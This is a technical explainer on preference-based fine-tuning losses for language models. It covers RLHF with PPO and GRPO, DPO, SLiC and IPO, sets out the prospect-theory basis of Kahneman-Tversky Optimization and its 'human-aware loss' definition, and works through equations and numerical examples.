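# Prospect-theoretic losses for aligning language models: KTO and human-aware losses

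## Human feedback, DPO, PPO and prospect theory

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a method for training a large language model on people's judgments of its answers. Each training example consists of a prompt, one answer and a label that marks the answer as desirable or undesirable. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and based its loss (the quantity that training drives down) on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. The paper also grouped KTO with two older methods, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in a family it called human-aware losses.

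DPO and the usual form of PPO training both start from comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe such comparisons as scarce and expensive next to plain approval or disapproval, and much of the interest in KTO comes from the possibility of training on these cheaper labels. Both that possibility and any separate benefit from prospect theory depend on what KTO keeps from the older methods and what it changes.

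### Demonstrations, comparisons and verdicts

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$, written $\pi(y|x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The literature also uses the word for the language model in training, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters.

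Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. A model that predicts web pages well may not follow instructions well, so developers add further stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the sequence that became the template, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to reproduce good answers written by labellers. Labellers then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, PPO adjusted the language model so that its answers scored well with the reward model. Learning a reward from people's judgements and then optimising against it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

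One of the paper's illustrative prompts reads "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". With invented answers, it can serve for each kind of data:

| Kind of data | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, for SFT | A prompt and an answer to imitate | A labeller writes five concrete suggestions, among them shadowing a colleague and asking for a new project |
| Preference pair | A prompt, two answers and a choice between them | Answer A has five concrete suggestions; answer B has two and then repeats itself. The labeller marks A as better |
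| Binary feedback | A prompt, one answer and a verdict | A user reads answer B and marks it undesirable. Nobody has rated any other answer to this prompt |

SFT doesn't use answer B, since it can only push the model towards its examples. The other two formats also carry information about what to avoid. A preference pair converts easily into binary feedback, with A as a desirable example and B as an undesirable one. Binary feedback converts into a preference pair only if it happens to include an approved answer and a rejected answer to the same prompt.

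Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 without human labels for PPO. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. That result made human feedback look worth its cost, and it explains why later researchers worked so hard to get the same effect with simpler methods.

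### The Bradley-Terry model

Training a reward model requires some link between a score for each answer and a choice between two answers. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $y_w$ for the answer that the labeller chose and $y_l$ for the one the labeller rejected, and suppose that each answer has a reward $r(x,y)$. The probability of the choice is then

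$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards changes nothing, and this property makes DPO possible. The model also assumes that all choices reflect a single scale of quality, so it cannot represent labellers who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

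Developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$ by adjusting its parameters $\phi$ to maximize the probability it assigns to the labellers' choices. The loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs.

### Reward minus divergence

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step would be to train the policy for the highest reward. Doing only that invites trouble. The reward model is accurate on the sort of text it saw in training, and a policy that wanders far from such text can find high scores that no person would endorse. It can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT:

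$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big).$$

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

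The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the log of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a factor of $e$, about 2.72, in probability, and a doubling is about 0.69 nats.

The quantity inside the average recurs throughout the literature on KTO. For a single answer, the implied reward is

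$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

If training makes an answer $e^2$ (about 7.4) times more probable, its implied reward is 2 nats, and if training makes the answer less probable, the reward is negative. The reward is calculated only from the answer's probabilities before and after training, so no person or reward model has to assign it.

The coefficient $\beta$ determines how heavily divergence from the reference model is penalized. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a 50% probability. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the better answer a 73% probability, at a divergence of 0.11 nats. With $\beta=0.5$, the probability rises to 88% and the divergence to 0.33 nats. With $\beta=0.1$, the probability exceeds 99.99%.

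### PPO and GRPO

Real prompts have too many possible answers for such a direct solution, and developers cannot differentiate through the sampling step because text comes in discrete tokens. The usual tool has been PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed for simulated robots and video games. When PPO is applied to language, the current policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes several small updates on that batch before drawing a new one.

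Two quantities drive each update. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better token $y_t$ turned out than what the policy could expect at that point; PPO normally gets the expectation from another trained network, called the critic. The probability ratio $q_t$ compares the token's probability now with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of the policy that wrote the batch. Write $c_t$ for the context, meaning the prompt and the answer's tokens before $y_t$. Then

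$$q_t = \pi_\theta(y_t|c_t)\,/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t|c_t), \qquad L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(q_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(q_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big].$$

PPO maximises this expression. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy generated it, and $\epsilon=0.2$. If its advantage is positive, raising its probability improves the objective only up to 0.12, where the clipped term becomes flat. If its advantage is negative, lowering its probability improves the objective only down to 0.08. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If a token with a negative advantage has risen to 0.15, the unclipped term applies, and its full gradient still lowers the token's probability.

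Clipping is meant to prevent repeated updates on one batch from ruining a policy. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$, −0.39 with no clipping or penalty, and at most 0.74 with a KL penalty instead of clipping. These results support the general idea of limiting each update, but they came from tiny networks on simulated tasks and are little help in choosing the right limit for a language model.

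RLHF uses both restraints. Clipping keeps the policy close to its recent version during each round of updates, and the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model throughout training.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as the AI developer DeepSeek describes it in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), drops the critic: the old policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward measured against the rest of the group,

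$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

These advantages then enter PPO's clipped formula, with $q_i$ now the probability ratio for the whole answer and the KL penalty inside the objective:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(q_iA_i,\;\text{clip}(q_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right].$$

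### DPO

PPO-based RLHF means training several networks and generating text throughout the run. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Their derivation begins from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises reward minus KL divergence is

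$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best policy, that is, takes the reference model's probabilities, scales up the answers with high rewards and renormalises. The normalising term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which nobody can afford to compute. But taking logs and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy:

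$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Here the insensitivity of the Bradley-Terry model pays off. Both answers in a preference pair belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and in the difference it cancels. Replacing the unknown best policy with the policy in training leaves a loss made only of computable probabilities:

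$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,r_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the implied reward, the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, and the average is over the preference pairs. The loss has the same form as the reward model's, with $\beta$ times the implied reward in place of a learned score. When training starts, the policy and reference model are identical, so both implied rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose after some steps the preferred answer has an implied reward of 2 nats and the rejected one −1. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 0.3 and the loss has fallen to 0.55.

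The gradient shows what each step does to the model:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\beta r_\theta(x,y_l)-\beta r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\Big].$$

A step down this gradient raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor in front is large when the implied rewards rank the pair wrongly, and it shrinks as the model gets the pair right. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. In their own tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF.

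The unknown term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels only when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. KTO has to deal with this term because it uses single answers, each labelled good or bad, with no second reward to subtract.

### Online and offline training

Standard PPO is an online method, meaning it trains on answers newly sampled from the policy. Standard DPO is offline and trains on a fixed set of answers that another model, or an earlier version of the same model, has already written. Rafailov and colleagues assume that those answers come from the reference model. For public datasets whose source model is unavailable, they first fit the reference model to the preferred answers, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the source model.

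The distinction between online and offline methods concerns where the data comes from, so it can be independent of the choice of loss. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes an intermediate class of methods that still learn from preference pairs but refresh them from the current policy, which exposes errors that a fixed dataset would miss. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which online learning often gave better results, though it argues that offline methods are still worth developing. Any difference in results between PPO and an offline loss such as DPO or KTO may therefore be due to fresh data as much as to a better loss.

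### How people value gains and losses

The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a person chooses one over the other. It does not model the subjective value of a single answer read on its own. Prospect theory provides a function for subjective value, although Kahneman and Tversky developed it for monetary outcomes.

Classical expected utility theory values a gamble by the utility of each final outcome, weighted by its probability. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) instead models people as valuing gains and losses rather than final wealth, and as weighting outcomes by something other than the stated probabilities. Gains and losses are measured from a reference point. An employee who expects a bonus of \$1,000 and receives \$600 may well experience a loss of \$400, while a colleague who expected nothing experiences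 the same \$600 as a gain.

On either side of the reference point, sensitivity diminishes: the difference between \$0 and \$100 feels larger than the difference between \$1,000 and \$1,100. People also show loss aversion, a stronger response to a loss than to a gain of the same size. The 1992 value function expresses all of this in two lines, with $z$ as the outcome and $z_0$ as the reference point:

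$$v(z) = \begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z\ge z_0\\[2pt] -\lambda\,(z_0-z)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z<z_0\end{cases}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets the curvature, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated both for each of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Over three one-hour sessions at a computer, each student chose between a gamble and each of a series of sure amounts. The point at which the choices switched gave the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the student found as good as the gamble. The median $\alpha$ was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median $\lambda$ was 2.25.

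A simpler part of the same experiment gave a similar result. The median student required a possible gain of \$202 to accept an even chance of losing \$100. The required gain was \$61 for a possible loss of \$25 and \$280 for a loss of \$150, so the ratio of gain to loss stayed near 2. The sample was small, and the students received a flat fee whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman argued from other studies that real stakes make little difference, but they were more confident in the shape of the function than in its exact parameters. KTO sensibly follows the same priority, borrowing features of the shape but not the parameter values.

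### One gamble, worked through

A person whose reference point is their present wealth has an 80% chance of winning \$100 and a 20% chance of losing \$100. The expected value is $0.8\times100-0.2\times100=\$60$.

The value function with the median parameters gives the win a value of $100^{0.88}\approx57.5$ and the loss a value of $-2.25\times57.5\approx-129.5$. Weighted by the plain probabilities, the gamble is worth

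$$0.8\times57.5-0.2\times129.5\approx20.1.$$

The sure gain with the same value as the gamble, its certainty equivalent, is $20.1^{1/0.88}\approx30$ dollars. Someone with this value function would therefore be indifferent between the gamble and a certain \$30 or so, which is half the gamble's expected value. Loss aversion accounts for most of the difference. With $\lambda=1$ and the same curvature, the certainty equivalent would be about \$56.

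This calculation omits the other half of the theory, probability weighting, which says that people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. The effect is visible in the students' answers. For an even chance of \$100 or nothing, the value function alone predicts a certainty equivalent of about \$45, but the median student's was \$36. For the gamble above, adding the 1992 median weights would cut the \$30 to about \$2, because the likely win counts for less than 80% and the unlikely loss for more than 20%.

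KTO leaves out probability weighting. Ethayarajh and colleagues reason that a person reading an answer never sees the full distribution of answers the model might have given, and so has no probabilities to distort. They keep the reference point, diminishing sensitivity, and separate weights for good and bad outcomes, and they replace dollars with the implied reward in nats.

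## What makes a loss human-aware

Prospect theory values an outcome by its distance from a reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues apply the same idea to language models, with an answer's implied reward as the outcome and an average of implied rewards as the reference point. The human value of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then

$$v\big(r_\theta(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q(\cdot|x)}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big),$$

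and a loss $f$ is a human-aware loss, or HALO, if it can take the form

$$f(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[a_{x,y}\,v\big(r_\theta(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q(\cdot|x)}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big]+C_{\mathcal{D}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the feedback data and $C_{\mathcal{D}}$ a constant that depends only on those data.

The implied reward now multiplies the log ratio by a positive factor $l(y)$. This factor may be constant, like DPO's $\beta$, or vary with the answer, for example to correct for length.

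The reference point distribution $Q$ determines which answers a given answer is compared with. If $Q$ gives equal weight to two answers with implied rewards of 1 and −2 nats, the reference point is the average, −0.5 nats. An answer with an implied reward of 0.5 nats is then a gain of 1 nat.

Subtracting the reference point can also remove the term that DPO removes by comparing two answers. With $l=\beta$, the implied reward under the best policy equals the true reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. If $Q$ covers answers to the same prompt, this term also appears in the reference point and cancels. In principle, a single answer can therefore have a meaningful score without being paired with a rejected one. Until training reaches the best policy, the implied reward measures only how far the answer's probability has moved.

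The value function $v$ must never decrease. In the published definition it must also be concave for gains, so that each additional nat of gain adds no more value than the last. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not require $v$ to be convex for losses, because a minority of people avoid risk for both gains and losses. The sign $a_{x,y}$ is −1 where lowering the loss should raise the answer's value and +1 where it should reduce it.

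### How DPO fits

Each DPO example contains two answers, but the formula evaluates only one at a time. The proof therefore treats the rejected answer $y_l$ as part of the prompt. The preferred answer $y_w$ is the one evaluated, and $Q$ puts all its probability on $y_l$. With $l=\beta$, $v=\log\sigma$, $a=-1$ and $C_{\mathcal{D}}=0$, the general formula becomes the DPO loss.

In the earlier DPO example, with log ratios of 2 and −1 nats, the margin of 0.3 becomes the preferred answer's gain over the reference point.

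DPO's value function shows loss aversion. Moving from 0 to 1 raises $\log\sigma$ by 0.38, and moving from 0 to −1 lowers it by 0.62, a ratio of about 1.6. For a move of 3, the ratio is about 3.7. In Tversky and Kahneman's function, the ratio is constant, with a median of 2.25, and sensitivity to losses diminishes as the losses grow, whereas in DPO it increases. The resemblance is also incidental, because Rafailov and colleagues got the log-sigmoid from the Bradley-Terry model of choices between two answers and did not fit it to how people value gains and losses.

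### How PPO-Clip fits

PPO-Clip, the clipped form of PPO, takes more work. Its objective concerns tokens, so the proof applies the definition to one token at a time and uses $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that wrote the batch, as the reference model. A token's implied reward is then the log of the probability ratio $q_t$, and exponentiating it gives back $q_t$. The value function depends on whether the token's advantage $A_t$ is positive or negative:

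$$v(z)=\begin{cases}\min(e^{z},\,1+\epsilon) & \text{if } A_t>0\\ \max(e^{z},\,1-\epsilon) & \text{if } A_t<0\end{cases}$$

Multiplying by a coefficient of $-A_t$ reproduces the PPO-Clip loss only if the reference point is exactly zero. PPO has no distribution $Q$ that makes it zero, so the proof must construct one.

The construction mixes the current policy with the old one. The log ratio averages to a KL divergence over tokens drawn from the current policy, which is never negative, and to the negative of a KL divergence over tokens drawn from the old policy, which is never positive. Some mixture of the two must therefore average to zero. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the old policy gave each 50% while the current policy gives them 80% and 20%. The log ratio then averages 0.19 nats under the current policy and −0.22 nats under the old one, so a mixture with 54% of its weight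 on the current policy brings the reference point to zero. That mixture gives the tokens probabilities of 66% and 34%.

This is valid algebra, but we learn little about PPO from it. With three or more possible tokens, many other distributions usually give zero as well, and PPO calculates none of them. An earlier proof in the same paper used a quite different distribution, over tokens after the end of the answer, where the two models should barely differ. PPO does compare each token with the critic's expectation, but it does so inside $A_t$, which the proof treats as a fixed coefficient.

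The mixing argument also works for any policy and reference model that give positive probability to the same answers. It would therefore make any non-decreasing function of the implied reward a human-aware loss, even if the loss has no reference point of its own. On this reading, requiring a reference point excludes almost no losses.

A second difficulty is that the exponential in PPO's value function curves upwards, so the function is not concave for gains and the construction fails the published definition. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the function steepens until a gain of 0.18 nats and then goes flat if the advantage is positive, but keeps steepening if the advantage is negative. A revised version of the paper removes the difficulty by dropping the concavity requirement and allowing any non-zero coefficient in place of the sign. PPO-Clip then qualifies, but the definition no longer includes diminishing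 sensitivity to gains.

### Why conditional SFT and SLiC stay outside

The definition implies that when the policy and the reference model are the same model, a human-aware loss must have the same value whichever model that is. In that case every implied reward and reference point is zero, and the value function, coefficients and constant may not depend on either model. DPO meets this condition because its loss is then always $\log 2$.

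Conditional SFT is not a human-aware loss. It trains a model to reproduce both good and bad answers, each with a control token that marks its quality, and then uses the "good" token to request good answers. Its loss is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$, which differs from one model to another even when the policy and reference model are identical. Ethayarajh and colleagues originally argued that converting an implied reward into a plain log-probability would require the reference point to equal $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for every answer. But all answers to a prompt share one reference point, and a reference model normally gives them different probabilities.

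The same objection applies to Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC). Its main term, the calibration loss, uses no reference model. It is the average over preference pairs of $\max(0,\delta-m)$, where $m$ is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for the preferred answer to its probability for the rejected one, and $\delta$ is a target for $m$. The loss for a pair falls to zero once the preferred answer is $e^\delta$ times as probable as the rejected one. With $\delta=1$, a model that gives the preferred answer twice the probability of the rejected one has a loss of 0.31, and a model that gives it half the probability has a loss of 1.69. SLiC adds an ordinary language-modelling loss to this term.

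SLiC's exclusion, however, depends on which versions of the definition and the loss are used. An earlier version of the KTO paper accepted a wider range of rewards, including the log-probability, and so counted SLiC's calibration loss as human-aware. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a refinement of SLiC that divides the policy's probabilities by the reference model's, and *BPO* (2024) writes the result as $\max(0,1-\beta h)$, where $h$ is the log ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. This version fits the definition by the same construction as DPO, with $v(z)=\min(0,z-1)$, although adding a reference model does not make SLiC's account of human judgment any richer.

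Removing the reference model from a loss means it is no longer human-aware. SimPO, an alternative to DPO, uses no reference model, and its reward is the average log-probability per token multiplied by $\beta$ (*HPS*, 2025). Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) keeps the reference model but fails to be human-aware for a different reason. It minimises $(h-1/2\beta)^2$, so an answer's value begins to fall once its margin over the rejected answer exceeds $1/2\beta$.

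The table applies both requirements and uses the rejected answer as the reference point for all losses on pairs. Here $z$ is the implied reward minus the reference point.

| Loss | Value function | Loss when policy and reference model are identical | Human-aware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log\sigma(z)$ | $\log 2$ | Yes |
| PPO-Clip | $e^z$, clipped | Minus the average advantage | Yes, under the revised definition |
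| SLiC with a reference model | $\min(0,z-1)$ | 1 | Yes |
| IPO | $-(z-1/2\beta)^2$ | $1/4\beta^2$ | No, since the value can fall as $z$ rises |
| Original SLiC | None available | Varies with the model | No |
| Conditional SFT | None available | Varies with the model | No |

None of these cases depends on loss aversion, because neither the published nor the revised definition requires it. Both allow the straight line $v(z)=z$, which has no loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity. That value function is still a poor choice, since a version of KTO that used it collapsed on a reasoning benchmark. Later work sometimes assumes that loss aversion is required. For example, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes $v$ as a function that ensures different weights for gains and losses.

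The name "human-aware" suggests more psychology than the definition contains. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose it by analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, which engineers design around the limitations of hardware, and they say they do not mean that a simple loss is fully aware of human behaviour.

### Grouping the same losses by shape

DPO, IPO and the refined SLiC can also be grouped without prospect theory. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of offline losses through a general class of convex functions, with all three as special cases. Each loss applies a different function to the same margin $h$: a log-sigmoid for DPO, a square for IPO and a hinge for SLiC.

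Tang and colleagues use the curve to explain regularisation, which keeps a policy from drifting too far from its reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, the hinge stops pushing the two answers apart once the margin reaches 10 nats. The square has its minimum at 5 nats and pulls the policy back if the margin grows beyond that. DPO's push weakens as the margin grows but never stops, and at 10 nats it is still a little over half its initial strength. A policy can therefore keep changing under DPO on pairs that it already ranks correctly. Tang and colleagues also report subtle differences between this regularisation and the KL penalty of standard RLHF, so a loss with the same formal objective as RLHF may not restrain the policy in the same way.

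Other comparisons use the same margin. *Cal-DPO* (2024) points out that the hinge and squared losses, unlike DPO's log-sigmoid loss, do not require the Bradley-Terry model. *AMaPO* (2025) analyses losses by the size of their target margin and its source, such as $\beta$ in IPO or the scores of an external reward model in a variant of DPO.

The human-aware family is usefully broader than the one Tang and colleagues describe, because it can include PPO and losses on single answers. But knowing that two losses both belong to the family doesn't show how they will differ in training. The shape of the loss function does, so Tang and colleagues' account is more informative for losses on preference pairs.

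### Members against non-members

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether human-aware losses improve a model by comparing two of them, DPO and an offline form of PPO, with two losses outside the class, conditional SFT and the original SLiC. They trained four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The training data combined three public human preference datasets, Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP.

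GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the answers that would have served as SFT targets for the same prompts, judging them on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. People had written many of those targets, which made them hard to beat.

The human-aware losses did as well as the others or better at every size. After correction for multiple comparisons, though, the gap was statistically significant only for the two models with at least 13 billion parameters, both from the Llama family. Only those two reached a 50% win rate, and only with human-aware losses. Up to 7 billion parameters, none of the four methods improved much on SFT alone, so there was little room for a difference between them.

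Comparing two human-aware losses with two that are not cannot show that being human-aware caused the difference in results. DPO and offline PPO both measure the policy against a reference model, while conditional SFT and SLiC's calibration loss do not, and this alone could account for the difference. Comparing SLiC with and without a reference model would be a cleaner test, since adding one is the only change needed to make its loss human-aware.

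The training settings may also have put losses that aren't human-aware at a disadvantage. Unless they state otherwise, Ethayarajh and colleagues used the default learning rate for DPO, which is a human-aware loss, to train every method, and they found that performance depends more on the learning rate than on any other setting.

The paper's abstract attributes the success of methods such as DPO partly to their being human-aware losses. The more cautious main text says it is hard to establish whether being human-aware helps, because human-aware losses and other losses are both very diverse, and it does not claim that human-aware losses are categorically better. It also concludes that no single human-aware loss is best for every setting. The experiment supports this cautious position but does not prove the abstract's causal claim.

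### Offline PPO with rewards of +1 and −1

The offline PPO in this test was a much simplified version of standard PPO. It generated no new answers, and instead of using a learned reward model, it assigned a reward of +1 to every preferred answer in the data and −1 to every rejected one. The old policy in the probability ratio stayed fixed at the reference model, whereas standard PPO updates it with each batch.

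Since the policy could now move far from that fixed point, Ethayarajh and colleagues widened the clipping range for the ratio from the usual 0.8–1.2 to 0.25–4. They added a KL penalty for stability and trained a separate small network as the critic.

Loss aversion is a poor explanation for the success of the version in the experiment, which used a wider clipping range. For a token with an advantage of 1, ignoring the KL penalty, ordinary clipping adds 0.2 to the objective when the token becomes $e$ times as probable and subtracts 0.63 when it becomes $e$ times less probable, which does look like loss aversion. With the ceiling at 4, the same increase in probability adds 1.72, while the same decrease still subtracts 0.63. For tokens with positive advantages, the version in the experiment was therefore more sensitive to gains than to losses.

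Offline PPO performed as well as DPO on six of the seven models but fell significantly behind on Llama-30B. It was also unstable and sensitive to its settings, though less so than standard RLHF. Its performance suggests that neither a learned reward model nor an explicit comparison inside the loss is always necessary. The +1 and −1 labels came from preference pairs, so each good answer still had a bad counterpart in the data. Even so, the result gave Ethayarajh and colleagues reason to think that a better-designed loss could learn from answers simply labeled good or bad, and they built KTO to do this.

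## The KTO loss, step by step

Offline PPO could learn from rewards of +1 and −1, but it still needed a critic, a clipping range and a KL penalty. KTO keeps the two labels and replaces the rest with a single curve. For each labelled answer it takes the implied reward, subtracts a reference point and passes the difference through a logistic function to get the answer's value. Training then raises that value. In the form that Ethayarajh and colleagues settled on, the loss is

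$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the implied reward in nats, $z_0$ is the reference point, and $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ when the answer is desirable and $\lambda_U$ when it is undesirable. The loss subtracts the value from $\lambda_y$, so minimising the loss maximises the value, and the loss is never negative.

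The order of subtraction depends on the label, so a good answer gains value as its implied reward rises above the reference point, and a bad answer gains value as its implied reward falls below it. When training starts, every implied reward and the reference point are zero, so each example has a loss of 0.5 if both weights are 1. The loss on a good answer approaches 0 as training makes the answer far more probable, and 1 as training makes it far less probable.

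With those weights, KTO fits the published definition of a human-aware loss. Its value function is $\sigma(\beta z)$, its reference distribution $Q$ is the policy itself, and the sign $a_{x,y}$ is −1 for good answers and +1 for bad ones.

The implied reward is a sum over the answer's tokens, so small changes add up. If each token of a 300-token answer becomes 4% more probable, the answer's log-probability rises by about 12 nats, making the answer more than 100,000 times as probable. KTO evaluates the curve once for the whole answer. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) point out in *Humanline* that every token therefore affects how saturated the loss is, meaning how close the value is to its floor or ceiling. They add that a method that zeroed out some tokens could destabilise training.

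### A logistic curve in place of a power curve

Tversky and Kahneman's value function raises a gain to the power 0.88. Ethayarajh and colleagues dropped the exponent because it makes optimisation numerically unstable. One source of instability is the slope, which is $0.88\,z^{-0.12}$ for a gain of $z$. It grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero, and every example begins training at exactly zero. The logistic curve is also steepest at the reference point, but its slope there is only $\beta/4$.

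Both curves are concave for gains and convex for losses, so sensitivity diminishes in both directions, but at very different rates. In the logistic function with $\beta=0.1$, going from 30 to 40 nats above the reference point adds only 13% as much value as the first 10 nats. In the 1992 function, the fourth step of any fixed size adds 76% as much as the first. The logistic function also has an upper limit, which the 1992 function lacks.

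The logistic curve is numerically convenient, but it also changes how large gains are valued. With an exponent of 0.88, the original value function is nearly linear, so a person with that function would still value a gain of 110 noticeably more than a gain of 100. KTO with $\beta=0.1$ assigns the two gains almost the same value.

### What beta controls

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how far from the reference point, in nats, the curve flattens. A larger $\beta$ bends the curve more sharply on both sides of that point, which in prospect theory describes a person who is more risk-averse about gains and more risk-seeking about losses.

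| $\beta$ | Nats above the reference point at which a good answer's value reaches 0.73 | Distance from the reference point at which the slope halves | Maximum slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 176 nats | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 18 nats | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 nats | 0.125 |

In DPO, $\beta$ comes from the RLHF objective, where it sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model. The first version of the KTO paper also took $\beta$ from there, defining the reward as $\beta$ times the log ratio, and the later version moved it into the value function. The two versions are algebraically the same, and in both, a low $\beta$ lets an answer's probability move a long way from its original value before the gradient vanishes. But KTO has no separate penalty on divergence, so the policy is restrained only by the gradient shrinking for answers that have already moved far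 enough.

### Label weights in place of loss aversion

In the 1992 value function, the coefficient $\lambda$ steepens the curve below the reference point. KTO instead has two coefficients, and the answer's label determines which one applies: $\lambda_D$ for desirable answers and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones. An answer labeled desirable has weight $\lambda_D$ whether its implied reward is above or below the reference point.

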